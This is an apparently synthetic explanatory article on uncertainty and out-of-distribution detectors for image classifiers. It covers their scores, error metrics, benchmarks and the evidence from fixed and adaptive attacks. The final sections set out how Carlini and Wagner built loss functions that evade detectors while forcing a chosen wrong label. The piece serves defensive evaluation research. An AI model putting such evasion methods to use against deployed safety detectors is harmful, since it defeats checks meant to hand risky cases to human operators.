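# Adaptive adversarial attacks on uncertainty and out-of-distribution detectors

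## What detectors do, and how novel inputs differ from adversarial ones

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every image one label from a fixed list. A network that has learned to tell cats, dogs and horses apart will therefore label a photograph of a bus, or a screen of static, as one of the three animals. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, said that classifiers fail silently when they assign a high probability to a badly wrong prediction. Their example was a diagnostic model that keeps classifying with confidence when it should pass a difficult case to a human.

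For that reason, a safety engineer building such a network into a car or a hospital system often adds a detector, a function that scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. The system then does not use the network's output for that input. The flag may set off a warning or bring in a human operator, as *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) suggests falling back on a simpler model instead.

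An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs unlike the network's training data, while an adversarial-example detector looks for inputs that someone altered to cause a wrong output. Many systems rely on an uncertainty estimate, a number computed from the model's outputs that should rise when the prediction is likely to be wrong. The same few formulas are used for all three purposes.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition of "unlike the training data" in earlier work, including theoretical papers, and proposed their own. They define a source of inputs as OOD if some region contains almost all of its probability but almost none of the training distribution's. For classifiers, the working rule is that an image is OOD if its true label is not among the network's labels. A car is therefore OOD for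 an animal classifier, while a blurred dog is in-distribution no matter how much the blur reduces accuracy.

### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. Write $Z_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

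and the predicted label is the class with the largest $p_i$. Suppose photograph A, a cat, produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Photograph B, a bus, produces the logits 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the probabilities 0.472, 0.316 and 0.212. The label is "cat" both times.

The simplest score is the **maximum softmax probability**, $\max_i p_i(x)$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Subtracting it from one gives a score that is higher for more suspect inputs. This score is 0.064 for A and 0.528 for B, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 passes A and flags B.

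Softmax probabilities are misleading if taken literally, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. A detector can still use these probabilities as long as unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones.

**Predictive entropy** uses the whole output instead of its largest entry:

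$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when three classes share it evenly. A scores 0.27 and B scores 1.05. But entropy can be high for two unrelated reasons, as Smith and Gal (2018) explain in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. The input may lie far from anything in the training data, or it may be ordinary but inherently ambiguous, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, which a detector should not flag as an attack.

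Telling these cases apart takes several predictions for the same input. One way to get them is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave it a reading as approximate Bayesian inference, under which repeated passes with different units switched off are samples of what the network might have learned. The other way is an ensemble: Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights. Let $p^{(m)}$ be the output of pass or network $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar p$ the average. A standard measure of **disagreement** is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, estimated by

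$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose one network outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and another outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Their average is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with entropy 0.86, while each network's own entropy is 0.39, so $I$ is about 0.46. If both networks had output that average, the entropy would still be 0.86, but $I$ would be zero because both would give the same probabilities, with cat and dog equally likely.

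Variants of this score are similar despite their different names. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of each network's output from the average, which equals $M$ times $I$. Smith and Gal showed that the variance of the softmax probabilities across passes is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of $I$. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the standard deviation across an ensemble. Since entropies cannot be negative, $I$ cannot exceed $H(\bar p)$. An input that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore also has low disagreement, and Smith and Gal point out that the usual attacks lower entropy as a side effect of raising the probability of a wrong class.

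The **energy** score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, goes back to the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_i e^{Z_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and energy also on their size. Take an image C with the logits 1, −2 and −3, each exactly 3 below A's. Its softmax probabilities are the same as A's, so the softmax detector passes it. Its energy is −1.07 against −4.07 for A, and a detector that flags energies above −2.5 catches it. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, an in-distribution photograph with a top probability of 1.0 and an OOD image of a digit with 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

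The **Mahalanobis distance** looks one step earlier, at the features $f(x)$, which are the activations of the layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

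$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which ordinary features vary a lot. If the features are uncorrelated, a gap of 2 along a feature with variance 4 adds 1 to the score, while the same gap along a feature with variance 1 adds 4.

None of these formulas directly measures unfamiliarity, so the detectors can fail even without an attacker. The central example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), is a network that has only learned to separate cats from dogs. It may find a cat-like feature in an aeroplane and confidently label it a cat. They argue that uncertainty scores measure whether the model is uncertain and feature scores measure whether an input is far away in feature space, neither of which is the same as being OOD, and that larger models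 or more data do not remove this mismatch.

### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose the softmax detector meets five ordinary animal photographs, which score 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, and four OOD images, which score 0.04, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.60. The miss rate is the share of inputs that should be flagged but pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. Moving the threshold trades one for the other:

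| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.30 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random input that should be flagged scores higher than a random ordinary one. The nine images make 20 pairs of one OOD image and one ordinary image, and the OOD image scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5.

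A deployed system has one threshold, however, and a good AUROC is a poor guide to how the detector performs at that threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set so that 5% of ordinary images raised a false alarm, the detector missed 4.3% of the OOD images from TinyImageNet and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a set of digit images, despite an AUROC of 0.90 on SVHN. They call the choice of threshold a safety-critical design decision and object to the common practice of picking a new one for each OOD test set.

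Papers also differ in which class they count as positive, which matters when comparing published figures. Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, as did *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark. Version 1.5 reversed the convention. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent, but in their image experiments Hendrycks and Gimpel label in-distribution examples positive and report precision and recall with each class as positive.

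AUROC is the same whether ordinary or OOD inputs are treated as positive, but FPR@95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, is not. If ordinary inputs are positive, the threshold lets 95% of them pass, and FPR@95 is the miss rate on OOD inputs. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers use the name for both quantities. Even when a paper states its convention, it may be unclear which quantity it reports. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, defines OOD inputs as positive but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified.

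### Novel inputs and adversarial inputs

A novel input is an OOD input that nobody has altered to deceive the system. A bus comes into view of the animal classifier because buses use that road, and the detector has no effect on how often that happens. An engineer can therefore collect a sample of such inputs, measure the miss rate, and expect about the same rate on further inputs from the same source. The rate may differ for other sources, as the ODIN figures show, but nobody is choosing inputs to exploit the detector's weaknesses.

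An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or chosen to make the system fail. If the system has a detector, the attacker keeps only the inputs that pass it. Of the four OOD images above, one scored below the threshold of 0.30, a miss rate of 25%. An attacker who could choose among them would send that image every time, making the miss rate 100%. AUROC has the same problem because it describes performance on randomly drawn inputs, not on inputs an attacker selects.

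Even an unskilled attacker can get past a detector by trying many inputs and keeping any that pass. If 5% of candidate inputs pass, independently of one another, an attacker who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. An attacker who knows the score formula can do better by following its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the score. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten detectors they studied by optimising against each one.

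Researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the attacker may replace $x$ by $x+\delta$ only if the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. Two measures of size are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A bound on the L2 distance limits the total change, while a bound on the L-infinity distance limits the change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may shift each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If all of them move that far, the L2 size of the change is 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also allow the attacker to turn one black pixel completely white, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

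A claim of robustness means little unless it states the budget, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, criticised earlier defences for considering changes of only 1/255, since images look the same to people at 8/255. A budget limits only changes to a given starting image, so it does not constrain an attacker who can submit any image, including the meaningless patterns that networks are known to classify with confidence.

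### What an attacker may want and know

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, with higher scores more suspect, and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Attacks on a system with a detector have four possible aims.

- **A wrong label that passes as normal.** The attacker starts from an ordinary image and looks for a change within the budget that makes the network mislabel it while $s(x+\delta)$ stays below $\tau$. A change that fools only the network is no use, because the system discards the output.
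- **An OOD input accepted as familiar.** The starting image is already OOD, and the attacker minimises $s(x+\delta)$. No label on the network's list is right for it, so any label that gets through is an error.
- **An ordinary input falsely flagged.** Here the attacker maximises $s(x+\delta)$ on an input that the network may well classify correctly. The damage is lost service, and perhaps an operator who stops heeding the alarms.
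- **An uncertainty estimate changed while the label stays the same.** Lowering the estimate on a mistaken prediction keeps the mistake away from the human who would have reviewed it. Raising it on a correct one gets good output thrown away. Accuracy is identical before and after, so a test that tracks only accuracy will not register the attack.

A defence against one attack goal may not help against another. Stoica and colleagues point to detectors that resist attempts to push the score in one direction but remain vulnerable to attempts to push it in the other.

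How hard it is to evade a detector depends on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels. A zero-knowledge adversary doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the network alone. This is a fixed attack, made without regard to the detector, and a detector that misses it will also miss stronger attacks. A perfect-knowledge adversary has the parameters of both the network and the detector and optimises against them together, so the attack is white-box and adaptive. A limited-knowledge adversary falls between the two, knowing the type of detector and how it was trained but having neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This adversary can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and rely on the resulting inputs to fool the real detector too, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

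Detection credit is the amount by which a safety analysis, such as a failure mode and effects analysis, lowers its estimate of risk because a failure would be detected in time. If an analyst assumes that the detector catches 95% of failures, the estimated rate of undetected failures is a twentieth of the overall failure rate. This estimate is justified only if the 5% miss rate holds for the inputs the system will receive in use.

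## Tests with unaltered novel data and fixed attacks

Researchers mostly recommend detectors based on two kinds of tests. They run the detector on images of things the network never learned to classify, or they attack the network alone and count how many of the altered images the detector flags. The test inputs don't depend on the detector in either case.

### Novelty benchmarks

OpenOOD, the standard test suite for unaltered data, pairs each in-distribution dataset with several OOD datasets, divided into near and far. In the first version, *OpenOOD*, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near sets are photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes.

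This division does not carry over to ImageNet-1K, whose photographs span 1,000 very diverse classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The "near" sets are the ones on which the detectors of 2023 performed worse, so those detectors' lower scores on near data are a result of the grouping.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for 21 detectors on 15 OOD sets. The table shows the best results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the paper's ImageNet classifiers, with miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. ViM combines features with logits, and Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed on features scaled to unit length.

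| OOD set | OpenOOD group | Lowest miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% (ViM) | 0.998 (ViM) |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% (Mahalanobis++) | 0.988 (Mahalanobis++) |
| Textures | far | 21.2% (Mahalanobis++) | 0.941 (Mahalanobis++) |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% (Mahalanobis++) | 0.967 (Mahalanobis++) |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% (ViM) | 0.927 (ViM) |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | none | 65.0% (Mahalanobis++) | 0.842 (relative Mahalanobis++) |

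These figures are optimistic because each row uses the detector that did best on that set, while a deployed system has to choose one in advance. But some of the older sets contain images that do belong to an ImageNet class, and when a detector correctly accepts one, it is counted as a miss. This may be part of why Textures, a far set, has a higher miss rate than NINCO, a near set whose curators checked every image.

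The last row is a new dataset that Rozumnyi and colleagues made from labelling errors in ImageNet. They took validation images that a reannotation project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 for which human annotators agreed on a specific label outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that had been labelled as an electric ray. Human labellers had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, so they are probably harder than most images a deployed classifier would receive, but they are unaltered photographs that nobody chose with a detector in mind.

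The ranking of detectors also changes with the data and the network. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ViM has an AUROC of 0.98 on Textures, against 0.82 for the maximum softmax probability, but on SSB-hard ViM has 0.66 and the softmax baseline has 0.72. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on Swin-T, a small transformer network. ASH, a method that prunes and rescales activations, averages 0.45 there, which is worse than chance, while the softmax baseline averages 0.82. Zhang and colleagues had also found that no detector performed best on every dataset.

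A published score can also be too high because the detector has learned to recognise the test set. Some detectors are fitted on OOD images and then scored on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held out the whole dataset instead. The AUROC of a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet features fell from 0.989 to 0.917. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that used no OOD data. The common practice of tuning a single constant on the OOD images that OpenOOD sets aside for validation did not inflate scores on either benchmark.

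### Uncertainty, distance and novelty

Li and colleagues describe a mismatch between what these scores measure and whether an input is OOD, which may explain why results depend so much on the source. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much error any feature-based detector must make, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both ImageNet and OOD features, which no real detector has. The oracle still could not fully separate the two on the harder sets. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model they tried, its AUROC on a set called ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features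 that a linear one cannot.

A second part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the OOD data. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing which OOD data the detector will face. This agrees with what Lee and Kang found using a different method.

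Scores computed from logits also confuse ambiguous images with OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and when Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Missing an OOD image is the more dangerous error, and across 14 models the logit-based scores missed over 60% of OOD images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate.

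The same argument applies to ensembles and dropout. Disagreement among their predictions measures uncertainty about which parameters are right, and that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited training data it would vanish, and no input would count as OOD under this score.

Uncertainty or feature distance can still be a very good proxy for novelty. ViM, for example, missed only 1.2% of iNaturalist plants. But Li and colleagues undermine the assumption that a proxy that works for plants will also work for an unfamiliar fish. This limits how much credit a detector should get, even when nobody is attacking the system.

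### Fixed attacks

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests 16 detectors from the OpenOOD suite against attacks on the classifier. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning they can be added to a trained network without retraining it. The attacks are fixed, though the attacker knows the classifier's parameters.

The simplest of the four attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel once in the direction that increases the classifier's loss $J$:

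$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in smaller steps and brings the image back within the perturbation budget after each one. Masked PGD alters a single small patch, with no limit on the size of the change. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. Lorenz and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of it. PGD and DeepFool changed the predicted label in over 99% of cases on every network, and FGSM in 59% to 95%.

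These are the AUROC values for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet-1K:

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An AUROC near zero means the detector ranks attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones. This is probably because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so the network ends up more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the softmax and energy detectors missed every PGD image. Reversing the energy score, so that it flags unusually confident inputs, would catch nearly all of them, but the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.26 against FGSM.

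The Mahalanobis distance is the exception under PGD, but it does no better than chance against FGSM and DeepFool. On unaltered ImageNet benchmarks, it also has the lowest average AUROC of the ten detectors listed in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, at 0.67 compared with 0.84 for energy. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on either natural novelty or adversarial images, but rarely on both.

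Some of their other results should be treated with caution. The published table has the same numbers for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 as for a Swin-T on ImageNet-1K, and in those columns the FGSM numbers also match the DeepFool numbers. This looks like a copying error. The results for ResNet-50 and the two CIFAR datasets do not have this problem.

Lorenz and colleagues also asked whether attacks change which parts of an image the network relies on. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to a classification, and compared the heatmaps of each original image and its attacked version by pixel-wise difference and structural similarity. A large pixel difference with high structural similarity suggests that the highlighted region has moved, while a small pixel difference suggests that it has not. They propose making such a shift part of the definition of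 an adversarial example. Their own data fit this definition poorly, because DeepFool changed the label every time but left the heatmaps of many images almost the same. The measure also requires the original image, which a deployed detector does not have.

Their paper ends with a four-level roadmap for testing detectors:

1. Use strong attacks such as PGD, with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM is too weak to recommend.
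2. Go beyond a small network on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet-1K.
3. Work out a strategy for countering attacks, bearing in mind that attackers can approximate the gradients of a defence.
4. Test against adaptive attacks, including altered OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar.

They want every new OOD detector to be tested at least at level 1. They included level 4 for completeness, and do not believe that defence against adaptive attacks is the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That position is reasonable for a detector that only has to deal with novelty. It is less consistent with their conclusion that post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use while adversarial examples can defeat them, because a detector could pass level 1 and still be easy to defeat.

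Fixed attacks also appear in applied safety work. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell landmines from grenades, projectiles and rockets in simulated images, and used the variance across 100 dropout passes as the uncertainty estimate. On the one image they show under attack, the variance rose from 0.222 to 2.454 under PGD with a budget of 0.02. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.001, it rose only to 0.278, although the network already misclassified the image. At an FGSM budget of 0.05 it reached 0.555, still below the 0.839 of an unattacked noisy training image. They call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the method may not work against every attack.

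### Detecting attacks in batches

Some newer detectors have much higher detection rates because they judge many inputs together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and test whether both could come from the same distribution. Their first statistic measures how widely the features spread. Let $k$ be a similarity that equals 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The spread of a set is

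$$V = 1 - \text{average of } k\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \text{ over pairs in the set}$$

and the statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the batch and that of the reference set. The second statistic adds random noise to each image and compares how the features respond, since attacked images tend to lie near decision boundaries and react less stably.

USAD combines the two and sets its threshold with a permutation test. It pools the batch and the reference images, repeatedly splits them at random, and recomputes the statistic for each split. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

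USAD flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images attacked with fixed PGD at a budget of 4/255, while an earlier test of the same type flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which raises the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten and all batches of 30. The spread statistic alone flagged 100% of batches of ten under the fixed attack but 19% under the adaptive one, so its perfect score against the fixed attack was little evidence of its robustness.

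These rates apply to batches, not to single inputs. A flag does not show which image was altered, and a harmless change in the data can also trigger one. An attacker can avoid detection by mixing altered images with ordinary ones. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch came from the fixed PGD attack, USAD flagged 35% of batches. As the share of attacked images approaches zero, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate. Batches with few attacked images matter most for systems in which a single wrong output can cause harm.

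### What a measured miss rate covers

Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 OOD images. The estimated miss rate is 5%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

and a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%. This interval is narrow, but it describes only further images drawn from the same source in the same way. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much this restriction matters. They repeatedly drew 655 images from each OOD set, and the miss rate varied between draws with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points. Between datasets the spread was 12.7 to 16.4 points, at least seven times as large. Collecting more images from one source reduces the first kind of variation and does nothing about the second.

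A fixed attack is a source in the same sense. The Mahalanobis detector's near-perfect AUROC under PGD applies only to images made by that procedure, with that perturbation budget, on that network, and switching to FGSM reduced it to chance. An attacker who optimises against the detector produces inputs from a source that did not exist when the test was run, so a larger sample of fixed attacks would not have revealed the weakness. Such attackers have pushed the detection rates of many published detectors close to zero.

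For novel inputs, the tests do support some credit, provided that the network, detector and threshold are the ones in use and that no OOD data from the test sources went into fitting the detector. If a source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the novel inputs and the detector misses a fraction $m_i$ of them, the overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

If 90% of novel inputs resemble OpenImage-O and 10% resemble Fi-ImageNet-1K, the miss rate for EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ is 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 65.0%, or 11.7%. An analyst may then reduce the estimated rate of undetected failures from novel inputs by 88%. More than half of the remaining failures come from inputs resembling Fi-ImageNet-1K, the rarer source. If the analyst cannot defend the 90/10 split, a cautious choice is to use the miss rate for the worst tested source, which allows a reduction of 35%. Even this assumes that no novel inputs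 will be harder to detect than Fi-ImageNet-1K. Neither figure justifies any reduction for adversarial inputs.

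## Attacks designed to defeat adversarial-example detectors

An attacker who knows about the detector has to meet three conditions with a single input. Starting from an ordinary image $x$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_i Z_i(x+\delta) = t, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

where $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. The network must output $t$, the detector must let the image pass, and the change must stay within the perturbation budget. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which makes it easier, so a detector that fails against targeted attacks also fails against untargeted ones.

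Gradient methods search for such a change in many small steps, each lowering a number called the loss. Without a detector, the loss only has to express the first condition. PGD can easily bring the image back within the budget after each step because the budget has a simple shape. For an L-infinity budget, it only has to clip each pixel value. The set of images that a detector accepts has no simple shape, so the attacker has to build the detector into the loss. There are many ways to do this, and an attack can fail because of which one the attacker chooses.

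In 2017, Carlini and Wagner built loss functions to attack detection methods from seven papers. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They searched for the smallest change that succeeded, rather than setting a fixed limit on its size, and reported the average L2 size of these changes, called the distortion. By this measure, a detector helps to the extent that it forces the attacker to make larger changes.

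### Building the loss

Their basic attack, which ignores the detector, minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Photograph A from earlier has logits 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. If the target is "dog", the loss $\ell$ starts at 4 − 1 = 3 and falls as the dog logit rises relative to the largest of the others. Once "dog" leads by $\kappa$, the loss stops falling, so making the network more confident doesn't reduce it further. With $\kappa = 0$ the network only just outputs the target label, and larger values give more confident mistakes.

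The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for $c$ by binary search, but a good value exists only if the gradient of $\ell$ stays at roughly the same scale throughout the attack. This is why they write the loss in logits. Softmax probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude, so a value of $c$ that works at one stage fails at another.

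Now suppose the detector is a second neural network whose output $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it considers the image altered. Carlini and Wagner merge the two networks into one classifier $G$ with an extra class, "adversarial", numbered $N+1$:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_i(x) & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x) & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

With photograph A's logits and $Z_D = 0.5$, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6 and wins, which means the detector flags the image. With $Z_D = -0.5$, it gets 2, and the label remains "cat". This works as long as the largest logit is positive. The attacker then runs the basic attack on $G$ with the target $t$. Any image that $G$ labels $t$ both fools the network and passes the detector. This product was chosen because it keeps $G$ close to linear, so that a single value of $c$ can work.

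Other detectors call for an added loss term. Kernel density estimation compares the features of an image with those of the training images $X_t$ in the class that the network predicts:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{u \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(u)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which it needs for the density to fall with distance. The detector flags images with a low density. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner add

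$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\ln \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

to $\ell$, where $m$ is the median of $-\ln \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The term is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training set, so the attack makes no effort to look more typical than that. They ran it in two phases. The first used the basic attack to find an image that fooled the network, and the second started from that image and worked on the detector, with its own value of $c$. To save time, they computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

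On MNIST, this attack raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. On CIFAR-10, it was unnecessary because the altered images from the basic attack already had a higher density than the originals 80% of the time.

### Results for ten detection methods

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's results. The fixed attack is their basic attack on the unprotected network. Several methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image or a set of activations as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the training data.

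| Method | Fixed attack | Attack designed for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Network retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70% detected at 40% false alarms | MNIST distortion 2.05 → 2.26. CIFAR-10: less than 5% higher |
| Second network that reads the image | MNIST: 98% detected. CIFAR-10: as above | MNIST 2.05 → 2.31. CIFAR-10: less than 5% higher |
| Second network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected at 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 0.169 → 0.227 |
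| PCA of the image | MNIST: detected. CIFAR-10: no detectable difference | Evaded by changing only the leading components; no distortion given |
| PCA to shrink the input | Not reported | MNIST: nearly 3 times higher at best, but still below an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers (first stage) | MNIST: 62% detected at 37% false alarms. CIFAR-10: 56% at 40% | Not reported |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Missed sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not reported |
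| Kernel density estimation | MNIST: detected. CIFAR-10: not detected | MNIST 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Variance across dropout passes | MNIST: 75% detected. CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST 2.05 → 3.68. CIFAR-10: about 5 times higher, at 1.1 |
| Blurring over 3 × 3 pixels | MNIST: 80% of low-confidence attacks undone | No increase |

The fixed attack was enough to defeat PCA of hidden layers and the statistical test, and Carlini and Wagner report no attack designed for either. The other detectors ranged from blurring, which gave no protection, to dropout, which required substantially larger changes to the input.

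Much of the original evidence for these methods came from weak attacks. The detector that reads hidden layers caught 99% of images made by FGSM or JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels. Against the stronger fixed attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged more than a quarter of ordinary images. They suggest that papers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, since a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

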